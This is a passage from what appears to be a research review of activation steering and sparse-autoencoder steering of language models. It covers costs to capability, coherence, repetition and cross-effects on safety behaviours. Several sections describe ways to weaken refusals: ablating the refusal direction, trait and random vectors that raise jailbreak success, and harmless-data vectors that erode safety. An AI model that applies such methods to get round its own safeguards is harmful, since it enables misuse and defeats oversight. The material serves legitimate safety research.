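A value might involve many features, and Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, describes a way to combine them. The method starts from two collections of text, one showing the target behaviour and one not, and measures how often each feature is active in each. If a feature is active with probability p in one collection and q in the other, its score is

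j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The score is the amount of information that the feature gives about which collection a text came from. A feature that is active 90% of the time in one collection and 10% in the other scores about 0.53 bits. At 60% and 40%, it scores only 0.03, and at equal rates it scores zero.

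Morise adds these scores over all features to measure how far apart the two collections are. It estimates how a vector would change each feature's activity rate, and picks features one at a time to reduce the total distance to the target as much as possible. A budget limits how far the vector may move the model from general text, which is meant to protect fluency.

In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was prompted to write a question about a given topic, without being told what kind. The vector was used to steer it toward one of seven kinds, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives, and a judge model classified the results. Increasing the steering strength raised the share of questions of the intended kind, to over 90% for four of the seven kinds, but eventually reduced fluency. The method beat another SAE-based method on six kinds. In a repeat on Gemma 2 9B, it beat prompting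 for the intended kind on five of the seven.

These are good results for SAE steering, but types of question are much easier to define than values. A judge can tell from the text alone whether a question is about causes, but not whether an answer is honest. Morise also applies the method to a safety-related task, mainly to analyse which features it selects.

The method also needs thousands of labelled examples for each target (10,000 to 16,000 in the Llama experiment). SAEs appealed to researchers in large part because they allowed steering without collecting examples. Morise gives up this advantage on the grounds that how easily people can interpret a feature does not necessarily predict how well it steers a model.

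### A replication on Llama 3.1

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the Claude experiments, because the company had not released the model or its SAEs. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tried the same procedures on Llama 3.1 8B with open SAEs in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026). They extracted interpretable features and steered the model with some of them, so the basic findings are not unique to Claude.

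But whether steering worked depended on the layer, the strength and the context. Some features also activated in unusual patterns that an automatic label could hide, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

Ronge and colleagues explain that this also makes feature labels harder to check. On the view they adopt, a feature stands for a concept only if it is reliably active when the concept appears and if changing it changes the concept's role in the output. Labels address the first condition, but there are too many features for people to check the labels by hand. Researchers therefore use steering to confirm labels as well as to control the model. If steering works only at certain layers, at certain strengths and in certain contexts, a failure could mean either that the label is wrong or that the setting is unsuitable, and a success at a hand-picked strength is only weak evidence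 that the label is right.

The replication relies on features in Llama resembling those in Claude. Llama 3.1 8B is probably much smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, and open SAEs have far fewer features than Anthropic's largest, so some of the fragility may come from the size of the model or the SAE. However, Anthropic's tests on Claude had already found unpredictable effects in other domains and a narrow range of usable steering strengths, so the results agree more than the difference in models would suggest.

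### Features and contrast vectors as handles on values

Researchers name a contrast vector after the examples they chose to build it, and an SAE feature after passages they read once training was done. These names describe text, not what happens when an experimenter adds the direction, so both kinds of direction need the same behavioural tests.

A contrast vector can pick up accidental differences between the examples used to build it. An SAE feature may be cleaner, since training pushes each feature to account for as much as it can by itself, but it may be too narrow. Claude 3 Sonnet had separate features for secrecy, manipulation, betrayal, biding one's time and openness, all of which bear on honesty. Turning up any one of them leaves most of the others unchanged. Templeton and colleagues also warn that a different SAE might divide dishonesty into different pieces, in which case "the honesty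 feature" would depend partly on the SAE's training.

The refusal directions of Joad and colleagues shared a small core of SAE features, which suggests that a group of features, rather than any single one, drives refusal. The ten-feature sums that Yu and colleagues used for moral foundations also suggest that values are spread over many features. If so, the most direct way to choose the group is to compare examples with and without the value. The SAE then serves mainly to filter the resulting contrast vector by removing the parts that belong to features unrelated to the target.

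Such filtering could help remove unintended concepts, which have been mixed into most of the vectors so far. A researcher who splits an honesty vector into features can see whether some of them represent formality or caution, drop those, and test whether the remainder still reduces lying. The test depends on the quality of the feature labels and the dictionary, and it would miss anything the SAE failed to reconstruct.

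The evidence on values is also much thinner for SAE features than for contrast vectors. The honesty feature in Claude 3 Sonnet corrected an answer to one prompt, while Herbster and colleagues tested their honesty vector far more extensively. For refusal, O'Brien and colleagues measured both the benefits of steering and the damage to the model's abilities, and the damage was large. AlphaSteer, which starts from a contrast vector, did much less damage on three other models, though the models and attacks differ, so the results are not directly comparable. AlphaSteer also steers selectively, whereas O'Brien and colleagues clamped their feature on every token of every request. A feature that switched on only for harmful requests might do much less damage.

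## Costs to capability and coherence

When O'Brien and colleagues clamped one refusal feature on every token, the model's maths score fell by more than half. Results for steering vectors built from contrast pairs range from no significant loss on a knowledge test to text that a judge rated little more than half as coherent as text produced by prompting. Much of this variation probably comes from how strongly the experimenters steer, which tokens they steer and which test they use.

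### How steering does damage

A fixed vector shifts the activation at every token by the same amount, including tokens that need no correction. If an operator leaves an honesty vector on while the model solves a chemistry problem, every later layer still receives an altered activation, even though there is no lie to correct. In the toy model with the honesty direction (0.6, 0.8), adding (3, 4) to an activation with a reading of 8 raises the reading to 13, about twice that of any honest example.

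Large pushes also move activations outside the range that later layers received during training. Raj measures the size of a push as a fraction of the typical activation length at the steered layer. Across 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, this fraction had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the rise in the model's error at predicting ordinary text.

Directions also overlap. Suppose the toy model uses the direction (1, 0) for arithmetic. That is not at a right angle to the honesty direction, so adding (3, 4) raises the arithmetic reading by 3. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the damage as the average squared change in the readings on every feature the operator did not mean to steer:

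J = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

h is the original activation, x is the steered one, and Σ is a matrix that weights changes by direction. If arithmetic is one of two other features and the second lies at a right angle to the push, the squared changes are 9 and 0, and the damage is their average, 4.5. Nobody can list all of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from activations on a sample of reference text. This gives the most weight to changes along the directions that the model uses most heavily.

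They steered Qwen 2.5 14B at various strengths and compared this measure with accuracy on six ability tests. The correlation was stronger than −0.9 on every test. But stronger steering both raises the measure and lowers accuracy, so the correlation can't show that overlap does more harm than steering strength.

Yang and colleagues have better evidence of overlap. Weak steering sometimes improved a model's scores on traits it was not meant to change, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the gain. The effect of a generic disturbance would not depend on the direction of steering in this way.

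### Losses on ability tests

Panickssery and colleagues ran one of the first checks. They rewrote ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a general knowledge test, to have two options, and measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the correct answer. Adding or subtracting their vectors at a coefficient of 1 made no significant difference. This is reassuring for gentle steering, but the test is easy because a model can get half of the questions right by guessing and never has to write anything.

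Raj tested steering in 56 cases, covering four models, seven behaviours and two directions of steering, and set the permitted loss of ability in advance. With a limit of one percentage point on three ability tests, the best choice in 32 cases was not to steer. On new questions, 23 of the other 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit.

With a limit of three points, 55 cases had a usable setting, and 40 of those passed both checks on fresh questions. With a limit of five points, 43 of 56 passed. The vectors therefore changed behaviour more reliably than they preserved other abilities. Raj applied the limit to the bottom of a confidence interval, so some settings may have failed because the tests were small rather than because steering did harm.

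The three protected tests cover general knowledge, science questions and choosing a sensible ending for a passage. Raj also ran the settings chosen under the three-point limit on two tests not used to choose them. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by 10 points on average, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6%. The maths test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Even so, an average loss of 10 points under a three-point limit is a strong reason not to judge steering by multiple-choice tests alone, because a maths solution takes many steps and an error in one can make the answer wrong.

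The table shows results for four of the 23 methods that Yang and colleagues compared on Gemma 2 2B with English prompts. A judge model scored each quality from 0 to 2, and every number is a change from the unsteered model. The steering targets were mostly topics and kinds of text, not values such as honesty.

| Method | Gain in the target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
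| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Trained steering with variable strength | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Most value vectors are built with the difference of means. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, steering with this method reduced fluency almost as much as it strengthened the target concept. The trained method expressed the concept far more strongly than prompting did, but its answers strayed further from the question. They applied every single-layer method at layer 20 in both of their models, and that layer may not suit the difference of means.

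### Coherence across fifty behaviours

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports the worst figure for coherence. Bas and Novak made vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, using Chen and colleagues' method for *persona vectors*, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite or for neutral conduct, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations at layer 15 under the two sets of prompts.

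GPT-4.1 scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and relevance to the question. They averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for answers from models that were only prompted to show the behaviour. They averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Bas and Novak report that steered models often abandoned the user's question to show the steered behaviour, repeated themselves or wrote sentences that did not follow from one another.

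These figures pool all 50 behaviours, and most have nothing to do with values. They include pirates, vegan advocates, Marie Curie, double spacing and the standard personality traits. The category closest to values is misalignment, which covers deception, manipulation, sycophancy, hallucination and power-seeking. The table shows how strongly the answers expressed the target behaviour in four of the five categories.

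| Category | Steered | Same model, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did worst where the model needed to recall facts, such as what Marie Curie discovered. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge. Honesty and harmlessness are much more like dispositions than knowledge, so steering toward them might reduce coherence less than average. This is a guess, because Bas and Novak report coherence only for all behaviours combined. Their misalignment vectors also push toward deception, and pushing toward honesty could affect coherence differently.

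Steering strength also matters. When Bas and Novak raised the coefficient from 1 to 20, expression of the trait rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped steadily toward zero. They don't state which strengths the 49.3 is based on. An average that includes the strongest settings would be low for any vector, so the figure is better evidence about careless steering than about the best results steering can achieve.

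When a steering vector for a vegan persona was built from more contrast examples, answers stayed coherent up to higher coefficients. Bas and Novak suggest that about ten examples are enough to find the direction, while a hundred or more remove noise and so allow stronger steering.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

If much of the damage comes from moving tokens that were fine already, an obvious remedy is to leave those tokens alone. The target and mirror methods of Herbster and colleagues do this. Both edit a token only if ρ, its reading on the honesty direction u, is below the probe's boundary m. For such a token, the target method applies

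h′ = h + (s − ρ)u

which moves the reading to a fixed value s. They set s to the average reading of the honest examples plus α standard deviations. The mirror method applies

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)u

which at α = 1 moves the token as far above the boundary as it was below it.

In the toy data, every honest example has a reading of 6.4 and every dishonest one has a reading of 1.4, so the boundary is 3.9. The honest readings do not vary, so s is 6.4. The activation (5, 0) has a reading of 3, which is below the boundary. The target method adds 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (7.04, 2.72), which has a reading of 6.4. The mirror method adds 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (6.08, 1.44), which has a reading of 4.8. The table compares both methods with uniform steering, which adds (3, 4) to every activation.

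| Reading before | Uniform steering | Target method | Mirror method (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 3.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 3.8 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| 8.0 | 13.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

A token with a value of 3.8 is just on the wrong side of the threshold. The target method moves it to 6.4, while the mirror method moves it only to 4.0.

Herbster and colleagues used much stronger settings than this in practice. For honesty, they set the target 36 standard deviations above the average honest answer and multiplied the mirror correction by 4. These settings would move the toy token with a value of 3 to 10.2, so selective steering can still push activations well past the honest examples.

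Tests of the cost of steering Llama 3.3 70B used MMLU, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with follow-up turns, and a judge model scores the replies from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares the steered model's answers with the same model's unsteered answers, so a win rate below 50% means steering made the answers worse. A compassion vector, built from kind and dismissive replies to people in distress, allows a comparison between honesty and another trait on the same model.

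The table gives MMLU accuracy and judged coherence. The coherence scores for the steered rows come from conversations in which the system prompt called for deception or coldness, while those for the unsteered row come from conversations in which it called for honesty or compassion.

| Method | MMLU, honesty vector | MMLU, compassion vector | Coherence, honesty vector | Coherence, compassion vector |
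|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 82.2 | 82.2 | 95 | 94 |
| Uniform | about 69 | about 75 | 89 | 87 |
| Target | 65.8 | 78.3 | 87 | 91 |
| Mirror | 78.9 | 82.1 | 89 | 95 |

Uniform steering lowered performance on all three benchmarks, and performance collapsed at higher strengths, where MMLU accuracy with the compassion vector fell below 25%, the level expected from guessing. The mirror method lowered performance the least on every benchmark. The target method preserved performance reasonably well with the compassion vector but lowered it on all three benchmarks with the honesty vector. On MMLU, honesty steering cost the target method about 16 points and uniform steering about 13, an exception to Herbster and colleagues' conclusion that uniform steering degrades ability the most.

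They attribute the target method's loss to where ordinary text falls relative to the honesty boundary. On Llama, tokens from MMLU and AlpacaEval prompts scored below the boundary or close to it, so the method treated them as dishonest and moved them the full distance. The mirror method moves such tokens only slightly. The explanation is convincing, and it exposes a gap in the method: the probe learned its boundary from confessions and cover-ups, which don't determine where a question about geology should fall. On Qwen 3.6 27B, the target method with the honesty vector lowered MMLU by only about 0.6 points. An operator would have to check where ordinary text falls on each new model, or include such text when fitting the boundary, much as AlphaSteer fits its matrix to ordinary requests.

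The mirror method might lose little capability because it steers more weakly. Under a deceptive prompt, it restored less honesty than the other two methods. On MASK, however, it scored within two points of uniform steering while losing about 3 points on MMLU, compared with 13 for uniform steering, so choosing which tokens to steer does seem to preserve capability at a similar level of honesty.

Coherence ratings barely reflect these capability losses. Uniform honesty steering lowered the knowledge score by 13 points but coherence only from 95 to 89, because the judge rated fluency, structure, grammar and relevance and did not check facts. Herbster and colleagues also chose their settings partly by requiring at least 90% of the unsteered coherence, so their scores show that some settings keep text fluent but can't show that steering generally does.

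### Repetition in long conversations

A steering vector that does no visible harm in one answer may do harm over many. Herbster and colleagues checked for this in their 20 conversations about concealed failures and in 40 longer, ten-turn conversations between a steered assistant and a simulated user in distress. They measured repetition by counting the sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn and calculating the share of four-word sequences that had already appeared. Both measures rise in any long conversation, so they compared the steered conversations with unsteered ones.

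With both vectors, uniform steering caused the most repetition, the target method less, and the mirror method the least. Under honesty steering, the mirror method repeated about as much as an unsteered model with an honest prompt, but the difference was larger for compassion. Within single answers, the share of repeated four-word sequences under uniform steering rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn, and coherence declined over the ten turns. Stronger uniform steering also lengthened the compassionate replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

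Herbster and colleagues' measurements suggest why. Uniform steering displaced the activations by the same large amount in every turn, while under the selective methods the activations drifted back toward the levels of the unsteered, well-behaved model. A selective method has less to correct once most sentences in the conversation are honest, whereas a constant push keeps making the same kind of sentence more likely.

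Some steered answers run on far too long. Raj had models write free-text answers to the same prompts with a vector subtracted, without steering and with the vector added, using vectors for sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. In 12 of the 288 sets of three answers, at least one answer was still running at 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 8B, seven with the refusal vector subtracted and five with the hallucination vector added. Raj had chosen these settings to stay within the three-point limit on ability tests, but none of those tests requires the model to stop writing.

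### Training the model or changing the geometry

Another remedy is to make the model less sensitive to the vector. *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) describes *KL-then-steer*, which fine-tunes the model before anyone steers it. Training adds a steering vector at a random strength and sign, and penalises the model when its next-token probabilities differ from those of the original, unsteered model. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the steered model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. Some batches include no vector, which helps the model keep its ability when nobody is steering.

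This training should in theory weaken the wanted effect along with the unwanted ones, as the paper acknowledges. It also requires fine-tuning, so an operator who chose steering to avoid retraining would lose part of that benefit.

A developer can instead apply the vector only during fine-tuning. Steering toward a bad trait during training reduces the pressure on the weights to learn that trait, and the finished model runs without a vector disturbing its activations. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model while steering it toward dishonesty, but their aim was to make it more honest, so their experiment does not test whether this approach preserves capability.

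COAST, a method from Nguyen and colleagues, keeps the activation's length fixed, sets its reading on the target direction to a chosen value, and searches for the point that meets both conditions with the least collateral damage. Suppose the target direction is (1, 0, 0), the activation is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the chosen reading is 0.6. Damage here is the sum of squared changes, with changes to the second number weighted ten times as heavily as the others. Rotating the activation straight toward the target gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), with damage of 0.53. The point (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) has the same length and reading but leaves the second number unchanged, and its damage is 0.43. COAST starts from the rotated point and moves in small steps toward points like this one. It slowed the models by 0.9% to 4%.

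COAST was up to 20% more accurate on ability tests than plain vector addition for the same steering effect, but it did little better than plain rotation. Averaged over steering strengths, the accuracy of COAST and rotation differed by about 0.3 points or less on each of four models, and rotation was slightly ahead on two of them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from preserving the activation's length, and little from how COAST weights other features. Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST only on weakening refusal, so it is unknown whether it reduces the loss of ability from honesty steering.

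### Whether honesty and harmlessness cost the same

The costs differ in kind, but none of these experiments measures an honesty vector and a refusal vector on the same model, with the same tests and at strengths that produce equally large effects. Raj includes refusal and hallucination, but averages the losses across all seven behaviours.

The clearest loss from steering toward honesty is in knowledge, and its size depends on the model. Llama lost up to 16 points on MMLU under the target method, while Qwen lost less than one. With all three methods, Llama lost less when steered toward compassion than toward honesty, perhaps because kind and dismissive answers separate much more cleanly than honest and dishonest ones. Separation can't fully explain the losses, since honest and dishonest answers separate less cleanly in Qwen than in Llama, yet Qwen lost less.

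Herbster and colleagues came closest to testing harmlessness with a vector against abusive language. A system prompt told the model to insult people, and the test measured whether steering with the vector restored civility on 42 new prompts. On Llama, all three steering methods raised the civility score from about 20 to between 79 and 85. On AlpacaEval, the target and mirror methods won 44% to 53% of comparisons at every strength, close to the 50% that means no loss. Uniform steering won 37% at a strength of 1 and 6% at a strength of 3, the setting that had restored civility. Its judged coherence at a strength of 3 was 90.5, so its answers were polite and fluent but nearly always worse than the unsteered model's. The civility and AlpacaEval scores come from different layers, 26 and 29, so they are only roughly comparable.

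Refusal vectors also make models refuse ordinary requests, and they can damage ability directly. When Sheng and colleagues applied a refusal vector to every request, Qwen lost its ability to do school maths, while AlphaSteer left that ability almost intact. For refusal too, most of the measured damage came from steering requests that didn't need it.

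## Effects on other safety behaviours

A steered model can keep its scores on knowledge and maths and still become more flattering, more prejudiced or more willing to answer harmful requests. Ability tests can't detect these changes, so some researchers have steered one behaviour at a time and measured the effects on many others. They call such a side effect a *cross-effect*, and the tendency of behaviours to change together *entanglement*.

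### Nine safety perspectives

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) combined 18 datasets into a benchmark with nine "perspectives". They steered models on five and measured the effects on all nine.

| Perspective | What good behaviour looks like | Steered? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining clearly harmful requests | Yes |
| Explicit bias | Disagreeing with toxic statements about groups | Yes |
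| Implicit bias | Avoiding stereotypes in multiple-choice answers | Yes |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Not contradicting a supplied text | Yes |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Not inventing facts | Yes |
| Social behaviours | Not flattering users, favouring brands, posing as human or prolonging conversations | No |
| Epistemic integrity | Rejecting popular misconceptions and not quietly altering a user's opinion when rewording it | No |
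| Normative judgement | Giving the accepted verdict on short moral dilemmas, with political views tracked separately | No |
| Reasoning | Answering science and other reasoning questions correctly | No |

Siu and colleagues removed the refusal direction so that models would answer harmful requests. They left out steering toward refusal because it makes models refuse almost everything, and because the unsteered models already answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. Their refusal results therefore show what else changes when a model becomes less harmless, but not when it becomes more harmless.

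The experiments tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two methods remove a difference-of-means direction. One sets the activation's component along that direction to zero, and the other sets it to the average for the negative examples. The third method is contrastive activation addition, and the other two add directions found with principal component analysis. The search for each method's best layer and coefficient excluded settings that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions.

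Their measure of entanglement is

E = √[ (1/n) Σ (y′ − y)² ]

where y and y′ are the scores on a dataset before and after steering, and the sum covers the n datasets outside the steered perspective. If four such scores change by 1, −1, 1 and −10 points, the entanglement is √(103/4), or about 5.1 points. Squaring gives large changes extra weight and ignores their sign, so an improvement in an untargeted behaviour counts as much as a loss of the same size.

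Entanglement was below 2% for reasoning in every case. It was highest for social behaviours and normative judgement, at over 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. In the most extreme cases, social behaviours got worse by 76%, removing refusal lowered accuracy on the moral dilemmas by 26%, and steering against hallucination shifted political views 25% toward the right or 28% toward the left. These extremes come from many combinations of model, method and target, so the averages are a better guide to what an operator should expect.

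The side effects also varied by model. Removing refusal severely worsened moral judgement and explicit bias in Llama but barely worsened them in Qwen, so a model that answers harmful requests does not necessarily become more prejudiced or less moral in general. The effect on sycophancy was more consistent across models, and it usually got worse when refusal was removed.

For refusal, conditional steering reduced entanglement at a similar level of effectiveness but did not remove it. In Llama, conditional steering against contradicting a supplied text left the model partly willing to answer harmful requests, far more biased, and less accurate on moral dilemmas. Conditional steering also worked poorly for bias, because the bias questions were so similar to ordinary instructions that the condition triggered too often.

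### A matrix of 67 behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured many more behaviours, most of them ordinary qualities of an assistant. These include empathy, humour, thoroughness, writing tests for code, strictness of refusal and detection of harmful intent. None is called honesty; the closest are uncertainty disclosure (the model states how confident it is) and evidence boundedness (it claims only what the evidence supports).

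One study made a difference-of-means vector for each of 67 behaviours from about 50 pairs of prompts, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A vector counted as valid only if it changed the behaviour it was made for in the right direction, which left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. The researchers then steered with each vector at five strengths while the model answered up to 96 prompts, ranging from coding problems to angry customer messages and borderline harmful requests. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

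For each pair of behaviours, Ong and colleagues fitted a line to the scores against steering strength. The slopes form a *cross-effect matrix*, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. If the vector for initiative raises the empathy score, the entry in the initiative row and empathy column is positive.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, which is roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, but a few exceeded a whole point. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B toward clear explanations of its policies raised its initiative score by 1.09 points. Steering along random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, although this check covered only a few cases.

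A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix, with some vectors making answers more elaborate, with more examples, initiative and explanation, and others making them terser. Many "side effects" may therefore be one change measured under several names. When Ong and colleagues removed this pattern, about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged, including most of the effects on safety behaviours in the Gemma models. In Qwen, however, the pattern also accounted for much of the effect on safety behaviours.

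The effects of steering two behaviours on each other are often asymmetric. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer has room for caveats, while an answer about what the model doesn't know covers less of the topic.

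The scores depend on the judge. A second judge model from a different family agreed closely with the first, but a human rater, one of the researchers, agreed with it much less often. The rater scored samples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the rater's and judge's rankings met the study's standard for agreement on only four, including harmful-intent detection.

### Predicting side effects before steering

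Measuring side effects directly took roughly 128,000 steered answers per matrix. A common shortcut is to compare vectors by cosine similarity, assuming that similar vectors have similar effects, but this predicts side effects poorly. In the tests by Ong and colleagues, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, or 23% for the best variant. It is also the same in both directions, so it can't predict a pair in which A raises B and B lowers A.

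Their own method uses only text that the model writes without steering. They train a probe for each behaviour, which estimates the judge's score from the activation at a layer a little after the one they steer. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the activation at that later layer from the activation at the steered layer. The forecast for steering with a vector v and measuring a behaviour with probe weights r is

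(Wv)·r

W estimates how the steering vector has changed by the later layer, and the dot product estimates how much the result changes the measured behaviour.

This can give the effects of steering in each direction opposite signs because each behaviour has both a vector and a probe, and the two need not match. Suppose W leaves activations unchanged. Thoroughness has the vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −1), while uncertainty disclosure has the vector (0, 1) and the probe (1, 1). Steering toward thoroughness gives (1, 0)·(1, 1) = 1, so disclosure should rise. Steering toward disclosure gives (0, 1)·(1, −1) = −1, so thoroughness should fall. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is zero, which would suggest that steering toward either behaviour doesn't affect the other.

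Ong and colleagues tested the method by holding out one steered behaviour at a time and comparing its predicted side effects with the measured ones. The table gives the average rank correlation between the two across held-out behaviours, where 1 means the rankings match exactly.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine similarity, adjusted for the spread of activations | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
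| Forecast from unsteered text | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the measured effects of the most similar vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Estimated limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. The forecasts beat cosine similarity but are far from the limit. Copying from a similar vector works better, but requires someone to have already measured the matrix.

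The method is more useful for predicting the direction of a side effect. In the 10% of cases with the largest predicted effects, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would rise or fall 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. Cosine similarity was right 66% to 75% of the time on the same test, and the differences between the two methods were not statistically reliable.

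The forecasts are worse at finding the largest effects. The cases they flagged included only 18% to 23% of the effects in the largest tenth. A list of the behaviours that steering usually disturbs identified large effects better. An operator could use a forecast to decide which behaviours to test first, but a forecast of no change is not a reason to skip the tests.

### Changes in attack success rate

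The side effect that most obviously affects safety is a change in the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers when someone tries to defeat its refusals. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured it with 100 harmful requests and two simple, published attacks. They used contrastive activation addition to steer six models (Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5). The vectors were for traits such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy, and none was meant to affect refusal.

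Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without an attack, the changes were usually below 15 points. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made attacks more successful, perhaps because these vectors make a model more compliant. But steering toward coordination with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights made attacks less successful, so a trait's name is a poor guide to its effect on safety.

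Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction. For one of the attacks, they compared each vector's cosine similarity to this direction with its effect on the attack success rate. In five of the six models, similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors, and vectors that pointed away from refusal made attacks more successful. The relationship was steepest in the largest model, Qwen 2.5 32B, where each 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with a success rate about 19 points lower per unit of steering coefficient. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, showed no relationship.

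The overlap also changed how often the Qwen models refused harmless requests. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points toward refusal, made them refuse many more, while the self-awareness vector made them refuse fewer. A vector that lowers the attack success rate may therefore only be making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

The correlation is strong, but a direct test gave weaker support for the explanation. When Li and colleagues deleted the part of each vector along the refusal direction, the average change in attack success rate shrank by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models, so that part alone does not account for most of the effect. They suggest that a model has several refusal directions, or that later layers restore the deleted part.

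Ong and colleagues found no such relationship. In all three of their models, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction had a slightly negative correlation with its measured effect on refusal, whereas the explanation predicts a clearly positive one. Both studies included Qwen 2.5 7B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the conflict. But the studies steered different behaviours, and Ong and colleagues scored how strictly a model handled ordinary and borderline requests, without using attacks. Overlap with refusal may predict the effect of trait vectors under attack, but a vector with little overlap may still be unsafe.

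Even a vector with no intended meaning can weaken refusal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that steering in random directions raised the share of harmful requests that models answered from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The later conference version gives a range of 1% to 13%, with similar risks from harmless-looking sparse autoencoder features. A model that refuses every harmful request can only get worse on this measure, so any disturbance that has an effect will look harmful. A rise in the attack success rate may therefore have causes other than the vector's overlap with refusal, and researchers need random vectors for comparison here as much as in tests of the intended behaviour.

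Vectors built from entirely harmless data can also weaken a model's safety. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors for following instructions or writing in a fixed data format made attacks substantially more successful. The vectors made replies less likely to begin with a refusal and moved the activations for harmful requests closer to those for harmless ones.

### Side effects that ordinary checks miss

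Tests for side effects can miss the important one. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity. *General* specificity means that steering preserves unrelated abilities, *control* specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviours, and *robust* specificity means that it preserves those related behaviours under unusual or hostile conditions too. Most of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks reviewed in the paper covered only fluency or ability, and none covered robustness.

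Goyal and Daumé III applied five steering methods to models with up to 8 billion parameters. One goal was to stop the models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, and all five methods achieved it. The models largely kept their general abilities and continued to refuse openly harmful requests. But they became much more vulnerable to attacks, even when the researchers built the vectors specifically to preserve refusal of harmful requests.

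The other goal was to make models follow a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. Steering achieved this too, and the models still answered correctly without a document. However, irrelevant or misleading text led them to wrong answers more often. Steering would have this effect if it made the models trust any supplied text more, without helping them judge which texts to trust.

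### Removing the harmful part of a vector

If different parts of a vector produce its intended effect and its effect on refusal, an operator could delete the harmful part. Li and Kasneci (2026) argue in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* that this is possible. They train a new direction to delete from the vector, whereas Li and colleagues deleted the usual refusal direction.

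The training has three aims. On harmful requests, words typical of a refusal should be at least as likely as in the unsteered model. On prompts about the steered behaviour, the output should stay close to what the original vector produces. On harmless requests, refusal should not become more likely. Whenever the vector breaks the limit set for the second or third aim, the training automatically gives that aim more weight.

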